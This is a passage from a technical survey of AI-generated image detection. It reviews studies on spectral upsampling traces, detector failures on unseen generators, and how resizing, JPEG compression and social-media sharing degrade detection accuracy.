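| SAN | 93.6 | 63.9 | 78.5 | 66.1 |
| DeepFake | 98.2 | 66.3 | 44.5 | 39.0 |
| Mean | 90.1 | 90.8 | 73.2 | 76.5 |

Augmentation greatly improved detection on BigGAN and GauGAN, probably because blurring and compression damage the finest detail, so the detector has to find other evidence, which more generators may share. But the scores on SAN and DeepFake fell by about 30 points each, and the mean hardly changed. Wang and colleagues attribute the SAN drop to the fact that only high-frequency detail separates an enlarged photograph from a real one, but they had no clear explanation for DeepFake. The kind of augmentation also mattered, since blur alone lowered the mean to 84.4 while JPEG compression alone raised it to 93.0.

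The spectrum classifiers were perfect on CycleGAN and StarGAN, which has a similar architecture. The classifier trained on CycleGAN did little better than guessing on ProGAN and StyleGAN. Zhang and colleagues' pixel classifiers, trained on the same two sources, averaged 77.6 and 75.5. Using the spectrum made CycleGAN's images easier to recognise across subjects but didn't help overall with other generators.

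Variety in the training images mattered more than their number. The ProGAN detector's mean was 81.3 when it was trained on 72,000 images of only two subjects, and 87.8 when the same number of images covered all 20 subjects.

Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, rebuilt the experiment from scratch. They confirmed that augmentation and variety usually help, but the results on three of the test models were unstable. Three training runs with identical settings scored from 72.6 to 78.3 on SAN, 72.4 to 76.1 on DeepFake and 84.8 to 90.7 on SITD. The SAN and SITD test sets are also small, with 440 and 360 images respectively.

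A small misreading of the augmentation procedure made an even larger difference. In their first version, Frank and Holz applied blur and compression either together or not at all, and this detector scored 93.7 on DeepFake, compared with 66.3 in the original study. A single score on an unfamiliar generator is therefore weak evidence about a training method, especially if the generator differs as much from the training data as these three do.

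It isn't clear which trace the ProGAN detector had learned. Wang and colleagues ranked the generated images by the detector's score and found little relation to visual quality for most models, which suggests that the detector used low-level traces instead of visible mistakes. But the average spectra of ProGAN and BigGAN images showed relatively few periodic patterns, so the detector may have used peaks too faint to see in an average, or some other trace. The same trace was present in images from StyleGAN2, which came out after Wang and colleagues first wrote their paper. The detector reached an average precision of 99.1 on those images without further training.

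### An unavoidable flaw or a design choice?

Two studies from the same period suggested that detectors might continue to work on generators they were not trained on. Durall and colleagues wrote that the spectral errors caused by upsampling are "independent of the underlying architecture". Dzanic and colleagues described a "systematic shortcoming" in how deep networks reproduce high frequencies. If every convolutional generator had this flaw, a detector based on it would also recognise images from future ones.

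The evidence for such a general claim was thin. Durall and colleagues compared four GANs with different training objectives, but all four used transposed convolution. The comparison therefore shows that the error doesn't depend on the objective, but not what happens with another upsampler. When they tested interpolation in a small autoencoder, it produced the opposite error.

Dzanic and colleagues trained on images from all five generators they compared, so their accuracies don't measure transfer to a new generator. When they plotted each image by its two fitted numbers, the generators formed separate clusters, with the least high-frequency content in images from VQ-VAE2 and the most in those from ALAE. StyleGAN2's average spectrum was closer to that of photographs than the other generators' spectra were, until the researchers restricted the fit to even higher frequencies.

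In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) tested the claim by changing only the last upsampling step. They chose this step because errors at the highest frequencies must arise in or after it. Before that step, the grid has half the final width, so by the Nyquist limit it can't represent frequencies above 1/4 cycle per final pixel.

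One study trained three GANs (DCGAN, LSGAN and WGAN-GP) on portraits of 128×128 pixels. The GANs had the same architecture but different training objectives. In the modified versions, an enlargement step followed by a convolution replaced the last transposed convolution. The enlargement inserted zeros, copied neighbouring values or interpolated bilinearly. The versions also differed in filter width (3, 5 or 7 pixels) and number of filter layers (one or three). Including the unmodified original, each GAN had 13 versions.

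The originals and every version that inserted zeros had the discrepancy, but 22 of the 24 versions that interpolated did not have it. Wider filters and additional layers didn't remove it from the versions that inserted zeros. Chandrasegaran and colleagues judged the spectra by eye, so the count of 22 depends partly on how close a match they required.

They then trained Dzanic and colleagues' detector on images from each original GAN and tested it on images from the modified versions. The detector finds the training images whose fitted numbers are closest to those of the new image and assigns the most common label among them. The table shows the share of generated portraits it detected when the last step used one layer of 5×5 filters.

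| Last enlargement | DCGAN | LSGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting zeros | 84.8% | 88.2% | 99.8% |
| Copying neighbours | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Bilinear interpolation | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

With the other filter widths and numbers of layers, the detector caught at least 67 percent of the portraits from versions that upsample with zeros and less than 0.5 percent of those from versions that upsample with interpolation. More training images didn't help. The results were similar on bedroom pictures.

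The change didn't make the images noticeably worse. The DCGAN with copied neighbours, for example, had an FID of 87.5, compared with 88.6 for the original. But all these models were weak by later standards. For StarGAN, tested at 256×256 pixels, the result depended on the upsampling method. Bilinear interpolation removed the discrepancy and the detector caught none of the images, but copying neighbours left the discrepancy in place and the detector caught 52 percent.

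Chandrasegaran and colleagues also cast doubt on the penalty for errors in the radial power spectrum that Durall and colleagues had proposed for GANs. They found that the published code combined the penalty with nearest-neighbour upsampling and three layers of 5×5 filters. In their own experiments, the same upsampling and layers usually matched the spectrum of real portraits without the penalty, so the improvement may have come from the new upsampler. They add that the penalty in the code only rescaled the generator's usual training signal.

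These results are counterexamples to the claim that the flaw is unavoidable, but Chandrasegaran and colleagues don't claim that interpolation removes the discrepancy from every generator. They also tested only one simple detector, which doesn't use spectral peaks. Frank and colleagues could still separate photographs from the images of a StyleGAN with heavily smoothed upsampling, though they trained their classifiers on that version. The modified generators may therefore have left other traces that Chandrasegaran and colleagues' detector was not trained to find.

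The excess high-frequency energy therefore depends on a design choice that a developer can change in one layer, perhaps for reasons unrelated to detection. Zhang and colleagues' spectrum classifier failed in the same way when CycleGAN's upsampler changed. So a detector can fail on a new version of a generator it was trained on, even if the rest of the architecture is the same.

### "Real" as the default answer

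When tested on the modified versions, the detector in Chandrasegaran and colleagues' experiment labelled almost every image as real rather than guessing at random. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) found the same pattern when they tested Wang and colleagues' ProGAN detector, which was trained with blur and JPEG compression, on newer kinds of generators.

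| Generator | Real images labelled as real | Generated images flagged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% | 80.8% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| Latent Diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% | 51.3% |
| ADM | 99.1% | 4.7% | 51.9% |
| DALL·E Mini | 99.6% | 4.9% | 52.3% |

The separate columns for real and fake images show that the detector called nearly everything real, so its average near 50 percent does not come from guessing. Ojha and colleagues describe "real" as a sink class, which takes in every image that lacks the trace of the training fakes. The detector has learned what ProGAN's images have in common but little about the features of real photographs.

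A simplified detector shows how training can lead to this. Let $a$ be the strength of a trace, with $a = 1$ in every training fake and $a = 0$ in every photograph, and suppose the detector learns the score

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(10a-5)}}.$$

Training fakes then score 0.993 and photographs 0.007. The training error is almost zero, so further training would teach the detector little else about either class. If a new generator leaves no such trace, its images also score 0.007. If it leaves a weaker trace, with $a = 0.3$, its images score 0.12. That is above every photograph's score but below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the detector would flag none of these fakes even though its AUC would be 1.

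A detector can fail on a new generator because its threshold is in the wrong place or because its scores barely separate fakes from photographs. To distinguish these failures, Ojha and colleagues used each test set's labels to choose the best possible threshold for it. This raised the ProGAN detector's accuracy from 69.2 to 93.1 percent on StyleGAN and from 79.3 to 93.5 percent on GauGAN. Most of the fakes from these GANs had scored higher than the photographs, but not high enough to be classified as fake. On Latent Diffusion and DALL·E Mini, the best threshold gave only 63.2 and 60.1 percent, so no threshold separated those fakes well from photographs.

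Wang and colleagues found that a detector can separate real images from a new generator's images fairly well but still misclassify many of them because its threshold is wrong. The version of their detector trained with less frequent augmentation had an average precision of 89.0 on DeepFake, but its accuracy was only 53.5 percent at the original threshold. The best threshold would have given 80.7 percent. They also tried adjusting the threshold using one real and one generated example from each test model, which a user facing an unknown generator wouldn't have. This gave 65.7 percent on DeepFake but made the results on CycleGAN and StarGAN slightly worse.

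Ojha and colleagues also found evidence for the sink class in a two-dimensional map of the detector's internal features. ProGAN's images formed one tight cluster, while ProGAN's training photographs, the diffusion images and the diffusion model's training photographs fell together in another. Such maps can distort distances, so the error rates in the table are better evidence.

They suggest that the ProGAN detector relies on the periodic pattern seen in average GAN spectra, which was missing from their average spectra of diffusion images. But the GANs in their figure are StarGAN and CycleGAN, and ProGAN's average spectrum had relatively few such patterns. Their other test connects detection to spectral patterns more directly. They trained Zhang and colleagues' spectrum classifier on all 14 CycleGAN categories and applied it to 19 test sets. It flagged every fake from CycleGAN and StarGAN,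 whose spectra contain a similar 3×3 grid of spots. On the other 17 sets, it flagged about 1 percent of the fakes on average and never more than 3.9 percent.

Those 17 sets include other GANs. The classifier caught 0.2 percent of ProGAN's images and none of StyleGAN's, so a detector can fail even on generators from the same family as the one it was trained on. In this case, the detector's success varied with the pattern in the spectrum. Detectors trained on diffusion models can also fail on GANs. A network trained on Latent Diffusion instead of ProGAN had a mean average precision of only 60.2 on GAN images.

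Training on several generators doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Ojha and colleagues trained a network on both ProGAN and Latent Diffusion, it did well on these two but still did poorly on other generators, such as GLIDE. The detector had learned to recognise a second kind of fake, but it still classified anything else as real.

### Features learned for another task

If training on labelled fakes makes a detector narrow, one alternative is to use features from a network trained for a different task. Ojha and colleagues chose CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million images with their captions. They left CLIP unchanged and used it to turn each image into a list of 768 numbers. They then classified these lists using only real and ProGAN images as labelled examples.

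In the simplest version, a new image gets the label of the most similar training image. If $\phi(x)$ is the list for image $x$ and $d$ is the distance between two lists, the detector flags $x$ when

$$\min_i d\big(\phi(x),\phi(f_i)\big) < \min_i d\big(\phi(x),\phi(r_i)\big),$$

where the $f_i$ are the training fakes and the $r_i$ are the training photographs. In the second version, they trained a linear classifier on the same lists. The table compares the accuracy of this second version with that of two networks trained in full, one of which is CLIP itself.

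| Test set | ResNet-50, fully trained | CLIP, fully trained | CLIP unchanged, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| GauGAN | 79.3% | 66.8% | 99.5% |
| Latent Diffusion | 51.3% | 50.7% | 94.2% |
| Latent Diffusion with guidance | 51.9% | 51.0% | 73.8% |
| ADM | 51.9% | 50.7% | 70.0% |
| DALL·E Mini | 52.3% | 53.2% | 86.8% |
| SAN | 47.7% | 48.0% | 57.5% |
| Mean of 19 test sets | 64.7% | 60.6% | 81.4% |

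The middle column is the most informative comparison because it uses the same network as the last column, but with all of it trained to recognise ProGAN's images. After that training, the network generalised as poorly as ResNet-50, accepting 98.4 percent of real images but catching only 23.0 percent of fakes. This is good evidence that the training caused the failure and that a larger or more modern network doesn't prevent it. The fixed network's original training also mattered, since fixed features from networks trained to label objects in ImageNet photographs did much worse than CLIP's.

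The fixed features also had weaknesses. The nearest-image version wrongly flagged 6.6 percent of the photographs paired with Latent Diffusion, compared with 0.4 percent for ResNet-50. It caught 85.7 percent of ordinary Latent Diffusion images but only 44.6 percent of those made with guidance, a setting that makes a picture follow its prompt more closely. Guidance doesn't change the decoder, so a detector that depended on the decoder trace alone should have caught about the same share of both. CLIP's features evidently also reflect something else about the picture. Ojha and colleagues note that the Latent Diffusion images closest to ProGAN's in this feature space tend to look less realistic.

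### Results on current generators

Later detectors have nearly closed the gap on the test sets that Ojha and colleagues used. In 2026, Uddin and colleagues reported a mean accuracy of 95.7 percent, compared with 69.6 percent for the better version of Wang and colleagues' detector and 81.4 percent for the linear classifier on CLIP features. The benchmark has 19 test sets from 15 models, since Latent Diffusion and GLIDE each appear three times with different settings. One of the 15 is ProGAN, which supplied the training images, so Uddin and colleagues are wrong to describe the benchmark as 19 unseen generative models.

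The remaining errors are spread unevenly across generators. Uddin and colleagues' own detector scored 76.3 percent on ADM. Tan and colleagues designed a detector around upsampling, using the relationships between neighbouring pixels. It averaged 87.6 percent but scored 50.0 percent on both CRN and IMLE. All these generators are several years old, so the averages don't measure how well a detector handles current ones.

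*Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) introduced a harder benchmark, AIGIBench, because published accuracies had passed 95 percent. All the detectors it tested did notably worse on face swaps and on images collected from everyday use, but most still recognised real images well. The detector PE-518 showed the same imbalance on the circulating images described earlier, missing most of the generated or edited ones but rarely flagging photographs.

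Such collections mix new generators with editing and compression. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) isolated the effect of a new generator more carefully in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*. They trained five detectors on 105,000 pictures, split equally among human artists, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. For the test, they generated 10,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which denoises with a transformer instead of a U-Net. They derived the prompts from human paintings they had set aside, so that the generated pictures would match them in subject and style.

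Each detector combines a fixed, pretrained network with a linear classifier, as in Ojha and colleagues' second version. The threshold stayed the same. The table shows how many generated pictures each detector missed and how many of the human paintings it wrongly flagged.

| Network | Missed, known generators | Missed, new generator | False alarms, new test | AUC, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.3% | 43.2% | 0.2% | 0.966 |
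| ConvNeXt-Base | 2.8% | 44.4% | 2.7% | 0.926 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.2% | 52.6% | 4.3% | 0.880 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.8% | 53.8% | 3.7% | 0.878 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.1% | 58.1% | 8.2% | 0.796 |

The detector using fixed CLIP features did best, but it still missed many pictures from a newer model in the same series. Its AUC was 0.966, so most of the new pictures still scored higher than most of the paintings. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the new pictures, but with some false alarms. ResNet-18 separated the new pictures from the paintings less well, so a new threshold would help it less.

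High miss rates matter especially when someone needs only one convincing fake, because, as Wang and colleagues warned, that person could generate several images and pick one that passes. At the CLIP detector's miss rate, at least one of three images would go undetected about 82 percent of the time, if the attempts were independent.

The finest upsampling traces can't explain all of these results. Each detector first shrank its input, in most cases to 224×224 pixels, and the new pictures were 768 pixels wide. A 768-pixel picture shrunk to 224 pixels can't represent frequencies above about 0.15 cycle per original pixel, so the peaks that an eightfold decoder produces above 1/8 cycle per pixel can't appear at their original frequencies. The detectors must have relied largely on coarser evidence, which didn't transfer well either.

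Their success also varied with artistic style. On average, the five detectors caught 75.8 percent of the pictures in the style of Japanese ukiyo-e prints but only 33.7 percent of those in the Realist style. The same generator made all these pictures with the same settings, so a uniform decoder trace is unlikely to explain the difference, although a trace may be harder to detect in some subjects than in others. The generator also imitated ukiyo-e worst. Thakur and colleagues measured an FID of 139 between its generated and human pictures in that style, compared with 83 between two halves of the human set.

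In this study, false alarms hardly changed, but the human paintings in both tests came from the same collection. The RealWorldBench test in *SSAFE* also replaces the real images, using recent smartphone pictures and photographs from stock-image websites alongside images from 28 recent generators. The table compares four training sets by the share of fakes caught from three generators and the share of real photographs flagged as fake.

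| Training set | Training images | Generation methods | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | GPT-Image-1 | Frames | Real photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGIBench | 288,000 | 2 | 90.2% | 72.7% | 95.1% | 34.4% |
| OpenFake | 50,000 | 35 | 70.4% | 100% | 98.9% | 70.3% |
| Universal | 50,000 | 28 | 98.4% | 92.7% | 81.6% | 3.2% |
| Curated | 10,000 | 8 | 98.3% | 94.2% | 80.8% | 1.7% |

Here two of the training sets led to the opposite error. The detector trained on OpenFake flagged Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and real photographs as generated at almost the same rate, about 70 percent, so it couldn't distinguish them at that threshold. The sink class, which takes in unfamiliar images, is therefore not always "real" and can depend on the training data. *SSAFE* criticises earlier benchmarks for their outdated real images, and a detector trained only on such images may mistake modern photographs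 for generated ones because they look different.

Covering more generators didn't prevent false alarms, since OpenFake covers the most methods of the four training sets and caused the most. The two sets that caused few false alarms gave nearly equal results, although one has five times as many images as the other and covers 28 methods instead of eight. The detectors trained on these two sets still each missed nearly a fifth of the images from Frames.

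## Why do resizing and compression break detection?

A detector can fail even on images from a generator it was trained on if they have been resized or compressed, and websites routinely do both. Resizing moves an upsampling trace to another frequency or removes it. JPEG compression keeps the trace at the same frequency but weakens it, and adds its own periodic pattern.

### Resizing moves the peaks

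Suppose a generator leaves a pattern that repeats every four pixels in a picture 1,024 pixels wide. The pattern completes 256 cycles across the picture. If software shrinks the picture to 768 pixels, there are still 256 cycles, but each now takes three pixels, so the peak moves from 1/4 to 1/3 cycle per pixel. In general, when the width changes from $W$ to $W'$, a peak at frequency $f$ moves to

$$f' = f\,\frac{W}{W'}.$$

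At 512 pixels, the peak reaches 1/2 cycle per pixel, the highest frequency that pixels can represent. At 400 pixels, it would have to be at 0.64, above this limit. Resizing software that smooths the picture before discarding pixels removes most of the pattern. Without smoothing, the pattern has the same values at the remaining pixels as a slower wave of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 cycle per pixel, so the peak appears there instead.

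The table shows the formula's results for all four peaks of a decoder that enlarges eightfold. An arrow shows where a peak lands if the software doesn't smooth the image.

| Width in pixels | Peak at 1/8 | Peak at 1/4 | Peak at 3/8 | Peak at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (original) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 768 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.667 → 0.333 |
| 512 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 → 0.25 | 1 → 0 |
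| 400 | 0.32 | 0.64 → 0.36 | 0.96 → 0.04 | 1.28 → 0.28 |

At half size, the remaining peaks are at 1/4 and 1/2, where a decoder that enlarges fourfold would leave them. At the other sizes, most of the peaks fall where no common decoder leaves any. A detector that has learned one arrangement of peaks may not recognise any of these new arrangements.

Resizing also disturbs the relationships between neighbouring pixels, which Tan and colleagues' detector uses. If nearest-neighbour upsampling has produced the row $a, a, b, b, c, c, d, d$ and software shrinks it to six pixels by averaging, the result is

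$$a,\quad \tfrac{a+b}{2},\quad b,\quad c,\quad \tfrac{c+d}{2},\quad d.$$

Resizing has removed the equal neighbours. If the original values rise by a steady amount $s$, the differences between neighbours used to alternate between 0 and $s$, but now they repeat every three pixels as $s/2, s/2, s$. This agrees with the table, where the peak at 1/2 folds to 1/3.

Enlarging a picture moves its spectral peaks to lower frequencies. Enlarging is also a form of upsampling, so an enlarged photograph can contain interpolation traces even though no generator was involved.

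Many detectors shrink every image to a fixed size before classifying it, which damages the traces even if the image hasn't been resized before. In *Improving Synthetic Image Detection Towards Generalization*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to make a close copy of a photograph and found that neighbouring pixels were more strongly correlated in the copy. Shrinking weakened these correlations. A detector trained on crops, which keep the original pixels, did better than detectors trained on resized images, even when the researchers resized the test images.

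Some networks also shrink the image in their first layer. *Are GAN Generated Images Easy to Detect?* (Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2021) removed this step from Wang and colleagues' ProGAN detector and made other changes, which together raised its mean accuracy over 12 sets of GAN images from 80.7 to 94.4 percent. These images were neither compressed nor resized.

### JPEG rounds away fine detail

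JPEG software divides an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and applies the cosine transform to each block. This gives 64 coefficients, one for each combination of horizontal and vertical frequency. The software divides each coefficient $D$ by a number $q$ from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. To display the image, a viewer multiplies by $q$ again, so the coefficient becomes

$$\hat{D} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(D/q).$$

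The divisors are larger for fine detail, which people notice less. In the standard table for brightness at quality 50, the divisor for the highest frequency is 99. A coefficient of 49 there gives 0.49, which rounds to zero, while a coefficient of 60 gives 0.61, which rounds to 1 and becomes 99 when the image is decoded. Rounding removes weak detail and changes the strength of what remains.

If a checkerboard raises and lowers the brightness of alternate pixels by one step on the scale from 0 to 255, its coefficient at the highest frequency is about 6.6, far below the 49.5 needed to survive at quality 50. The next table shows how strong the checkerboard must be to survive at other quality settings in the widely used libjpeg software, assuming an otherwise flat area.

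| JPEG quality | Divisor at the highest frequency | Weakest checkerboard that survives, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 90 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 75 | 50 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 99 | 7.5 |

Compression that hardly changes how a picture looks can therefore erase a one-step checkerboard. In textured areas, the picture's own detail adds to the same coefficient and may push it over a rounding threshold, so a statistical trace of the pattern can remain.

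Slower patterns survive JPEG compression better because their divisors are generally smaller. At quality 50, the divisor for a purely horizontal wave is 51 at 3/8 cycle per pixel, 24 at 1/4 and 10 at 1/8. A decoder that upsamples eightfold produces its slowest peak at 1/8, so that peak is the most likely to survive.

But JPEG's block grid creates peaks at the same frequencies, because the software rounds each block separately, so brightness can jump slightly at the block edges. At very low quality the blocks become visible, as in an enlarged picture of a roofline in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

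In 2023, Corvi and colleagues looked for Stable Diffusion's periodic pattern after blurring, sharpening, resizing and JPEG compression. In most cases they could hardly match the altered pattern to the original, and strong compression hid the pattern completely. They could attribute a similar pattern in some other diffusion images to JPEG because they knew how the training photographs had been compressed. Neither this study nor *Beyond Spectral Peaks* offers a way to distinguish a decoder's peaks from JPEG peaks at the same frequencies in a single image of unknown history.

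Resizing a generated picture before compressing it would, in principle, separate the decoder's peaks from JPEG's. If someone shrinks the picture to three quarters of its size and then saves it as a JPEG, the decoder's peaks move to multiples of 1/6, while JPEG adds new ones at multiples of 1/8. However, a photograph that someone has compressed, shrunk by the same amount and compressed again would also have peaks at multiples of 1/6, left by the first compression.

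### Losses in controlled tests

Frank and colleagues trained a small network to sort bedroom pictures into photographs and the output of four GANs. It was 99.64 percent accurate on the pictures' cosine transforms but did much worse on altered images. In each test, the researchers altered about half of the images.

| Alteration | Accuracy, trained on unaltered images | Accuracy, trained on altered images too |
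|---|---|---|
| Blur | 61.42% | 93.61% |
| Cropping by 5 to 20 percent, then enlarging | 83.52% | 98.83% |
| JPEG compression at quality 10 to 75 | 71.86% | 94.83% |
| Added noise | 48.99% | 89.56% |

These figures understate the loss of accuracy because half of the images were unaltered. If the network did as well on those as before, its accuracy was about 44 percent on the compressed images and close to zero on the noisy ones. Random guessing among the five sources would give 20 percent. Cropping and enlarging an image removes little detail but stretches it by 5 to 25 percent, which moves the peaks. Accuracy on these images alone was about 67 percent.

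Gragnaniello and colleagues measured the share of fakes that seven detectors caught when 5 percent of real images were wrongly flagged. Several detectors did much worse when the images were compressed or resized, while those trained on altered images were more stable. The researchers call the effect of halving an image's size "catastrophic". Halving removes all frequencies above 1/4 cycle per pixel, where the copies from the last upsampling step lie.

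In their 2022 study, Corvi and colleagues took a large random crop of each image, resized it to 200×200 pixels and compressed it at a JPEG quality between 65 and 100. The table shows averages over 12 generators for four detectors trained only on ProGAN.

| Detector | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' spectrum classifier | 70.5% | 52.7% | 0.752 | 0.527 |
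| PatchForensics, which judges small patches | 51.9% | 50.4% | 0.832 | 0.692 |
| Wang and colleagues' detector | 59.5% | 55.8% | 0.786 | 0.750 |
| Gragnaniello and colleagues' detector | 75.8% | 61.5% | 0.928 | 0.908 |

The spectrum classifier's AUC fell to chance even on ProGAN, from 0.992 to 0.485. The crops varied in size, so each image was resized by a different factor, and the peaks no longer had a common position that the classifier could use.

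Gragnaniello and colleagues' detector failed differently. It still scored most fakes higher than most photographs, so its AUC hardly changed, but its threshold no longer separated the two. On images from the face generator EG3D, its AUC fell only from 1.00 to 0.966, while its accuracy fell from 99.4 to 56.8 percent.

Corvi and colleagues then averaged this detector's scores with those of a version trained on Latent Diffusion and recalibrated the averages using two real and two generated images per generator. Accuracy on the processed images rose from 64.5 to 87.8 percent. Someone checking a single image of unknown origin wouldn't have such examples.

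The scores before processing may overstate how well the detectors work. Corvi and colleagues point out that the photographs were JPEGs and the generated images were not, which can make the two easier to tell apart. But not all the detectors they tested benefited from this difference. On images generated by ADM, the AUC of Gragnaniello and colleagues' detector rose from 0.574 to 0.772 after processing.

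### Images from social networks

For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) uploaded 60,000 real and generated images to Facebook, Telegram and X and downloaded them again. Facebook shrank images wider than 720 pixels and used JPEG qualities from 61 to 92. Telegram shrank images taller than 800 pixels and used quality 85. X shrank images wider than 1,200 pixels and used quality 87, but left images up to 768×768 pixels untouched.

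Six detectors were trained on unshared images from StyleGAN2 and SDXL, along with photographs that included the FFHQ portraits. The table shows the share of StyleGAN2 images each detector caught and the share of FFHQ portraits it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Caught, unshared | Caught, Facebook | Caught, Telegram | Caught, X | False alarms, unshared | False alarms, Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
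| NPR (neighbouring pixels) | 100% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| P2G (CLIP with text prompts) | 93% | 2% | 7% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| R50-E2P (fixed ResNet-50 features) | 99% | 66% | 48% | 48% | 4% | 26% |
| MISLNet (learned noise filters) | 100% | 72% | 69% | 98% | 1% | 59% |
| R50-ND (Corvi and colleagues' design) | 100% | 85% | 93% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| CLIP-D (fixed CLIP features) | 94% | 80% | 88% | 91% | 5% | 21% |

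Mild JPEG compression alone is enough to defeat NPR, the detector by Tan and colleagues. NPR lost almost all its ability to detect StyleGAN2 images after X compressed them, although it had trained on images from that generator. The images are 1,024 pixels wide, so X compressed them at quality 87 without resizing them. At that quality, a checkerboard in a flat area must have an amplitude of about two brightness steps to survive. X didn't alter the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, which are 512 pixels wide, and NPR's detection rate on them stayed at 43 percent.

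Resizing probably lowered detection rates further. NPR's detection rate on SDXL images, which are also 1,024 pixels wide, fell from 100 to 62 percent on X. It fell to 32 percent on Telegram and 21 percent on Facebook, which both shrank the images. But Telegram also compressed images slightly more strongly than X, and Facebook's compression varied from image to image, so compression may explain part of the difference.

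P2G failed almost as badly on StyleGAN2, although it builds on CLIP. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that this is because its training included no JPEG compression. CLIP-D, which also builds on CLIP but was trained on compressed images, held up much better. P2G still detected 97 percent of the SDXL images from Facebook, so the evidence it uses had survived in those images but not in the StyleGAN2 images.

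MISLNet's detection rate on images from StyleGAN3, a generator it had not trained on, rose from 0 to 78 percent after the images passed through Facebook. But it also flagged 59 percent of the real FFHQ portraits from Facebook as fake. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from labelling more images as fake, whether they were real or generated.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 1,975 images, real and fake, that people had already shared and suspected of being fake. The images came from social media and the detection website TrueMedia.org. NPR's AUC fell from 0.98 on its original test data to 0.53, and the detector caught 29 percent of the fakes. The AUC of UnivFD, the linear classifier on CLIP features by Ojha and colleagues, fell from 0.94 to 0.56. UnivFD caught 99.9 percent of the fakes, but only because it flagged nearly every image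 as fake. The best commercial detector had an AUC of 0.90 and caught 71 percent of the fakes.

These results can't show how much resizing and compression hurt detection, because the images also came from newer or unknown generators, and some were partly edited or had text added. Further training on 60 percent of the collection raised NPR's AUC only to 0.73.

### Why robustness tests seem to disagree

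Some detectors tolerate mild compression but fail on resized images, while others do the reverse. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares five detectors on images from 20 subsets of AIGIBench, changing one factor at a time. The table shows balanced accuracy. CuRe is the paper's own detector.

| Detector | JPEG 100 | JPEG 90 | JPEG 50 | JPEG 30 | Three-quarter size | Half size |
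|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 72.2% | 70.6% | 64.8% | 71.5% | 71.2% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 64.7% | 72.7% | 63.1% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 82.0% | 74.2% | 70.5% | 82.2% | 75.4% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 74.7% | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| CuRe | 92.8% | 93.1% | 91.7% | 90.4% | 92.9% | 92.2% |

DRCT's accuracy drops by only 1.4 points when compression quality falls from 100 to 90, but by 10 points at half size. GAPL's accuracy doesn't drop at half size, but it drops by nearly 17 points at quality 30.

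Resizing and compression damage different evidence, which may explain the contrast. Mild JPEG compression leaves most patterns at their original frequencies, so a detector that relies on those frequencies can still work. Halving the image size moves every pattern to a different frequency and removes the finest ones. This would have less effect on a detector that relies on coarser texture or that shrinks every input to the same small size. Strong compression could still harm such a detector by altering the texture and adding block edges. The study doesn't test which evidence each detector uses.

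The direction of resizing matters too. In *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), GAPL did better than the paper's new detector on images shrunk to half size. On images enlarged to double size, GAPL's accuracy fell to 88.2 percent, while the new detector's stayed above 95. Good results in only one direction are therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust to resizing.

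The same is true of compression strength. *FAIR* (2026) describes a training method that raised the accuracy of the detector PatchCraft by 18.55 points at quality 95 but left the detector worse than the original at quality 50. The paper attributes the reversal to the 8×8 blocks that appear at low quality.

Accuracy after JPEG compression also differs between generators. In *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026), accuracy on StarGAN images fell from 96.95 percent to 92.4 percent at quality 30, and the drop was larger for Midjourney. The paper suggests that diffusion traces lie mainly at high frequencies, which JPEG weakens most, but a comparison of one GAN with one diffusion model is weak evidence for this. In *DailyBench* (2026), a detector trained on Qwen-Image images was tested at quality 50 and was 73.8 percent accurate on Stable Diffusion 3.5, 81.7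 percent on FLUX.2 and 84.7 percent on Z-Image.

Detectors can misclassify many compressed images even when their training included such images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Driven Orthogonal Learning with Complementary Feature Mining for Robust Synthetic Image Detection*, compressed every test image from 17 generators, most of them GANs. Their own detector, trained partly on compressed images, was the best of nine, with a mean accuracy of 75.4 percent. They say compression harms detection because it removes fine detail and leaves marks that detectors confuse with those of a generator.

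Li and colleagues' detector withstood resizing better than its design would suggest. They used the highest frequencies, where spectral tail uplift occurs, to help train it. An image at half size cannot represent any of those frequencies, yet balanced accuracy fell only from 98.62 to 97.27 percent, so the detector must have had other evidence. The test used GenImage, a large benchmark whose original files differ in ways unrelated to how generators produce images.

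### Detectors that learn file history

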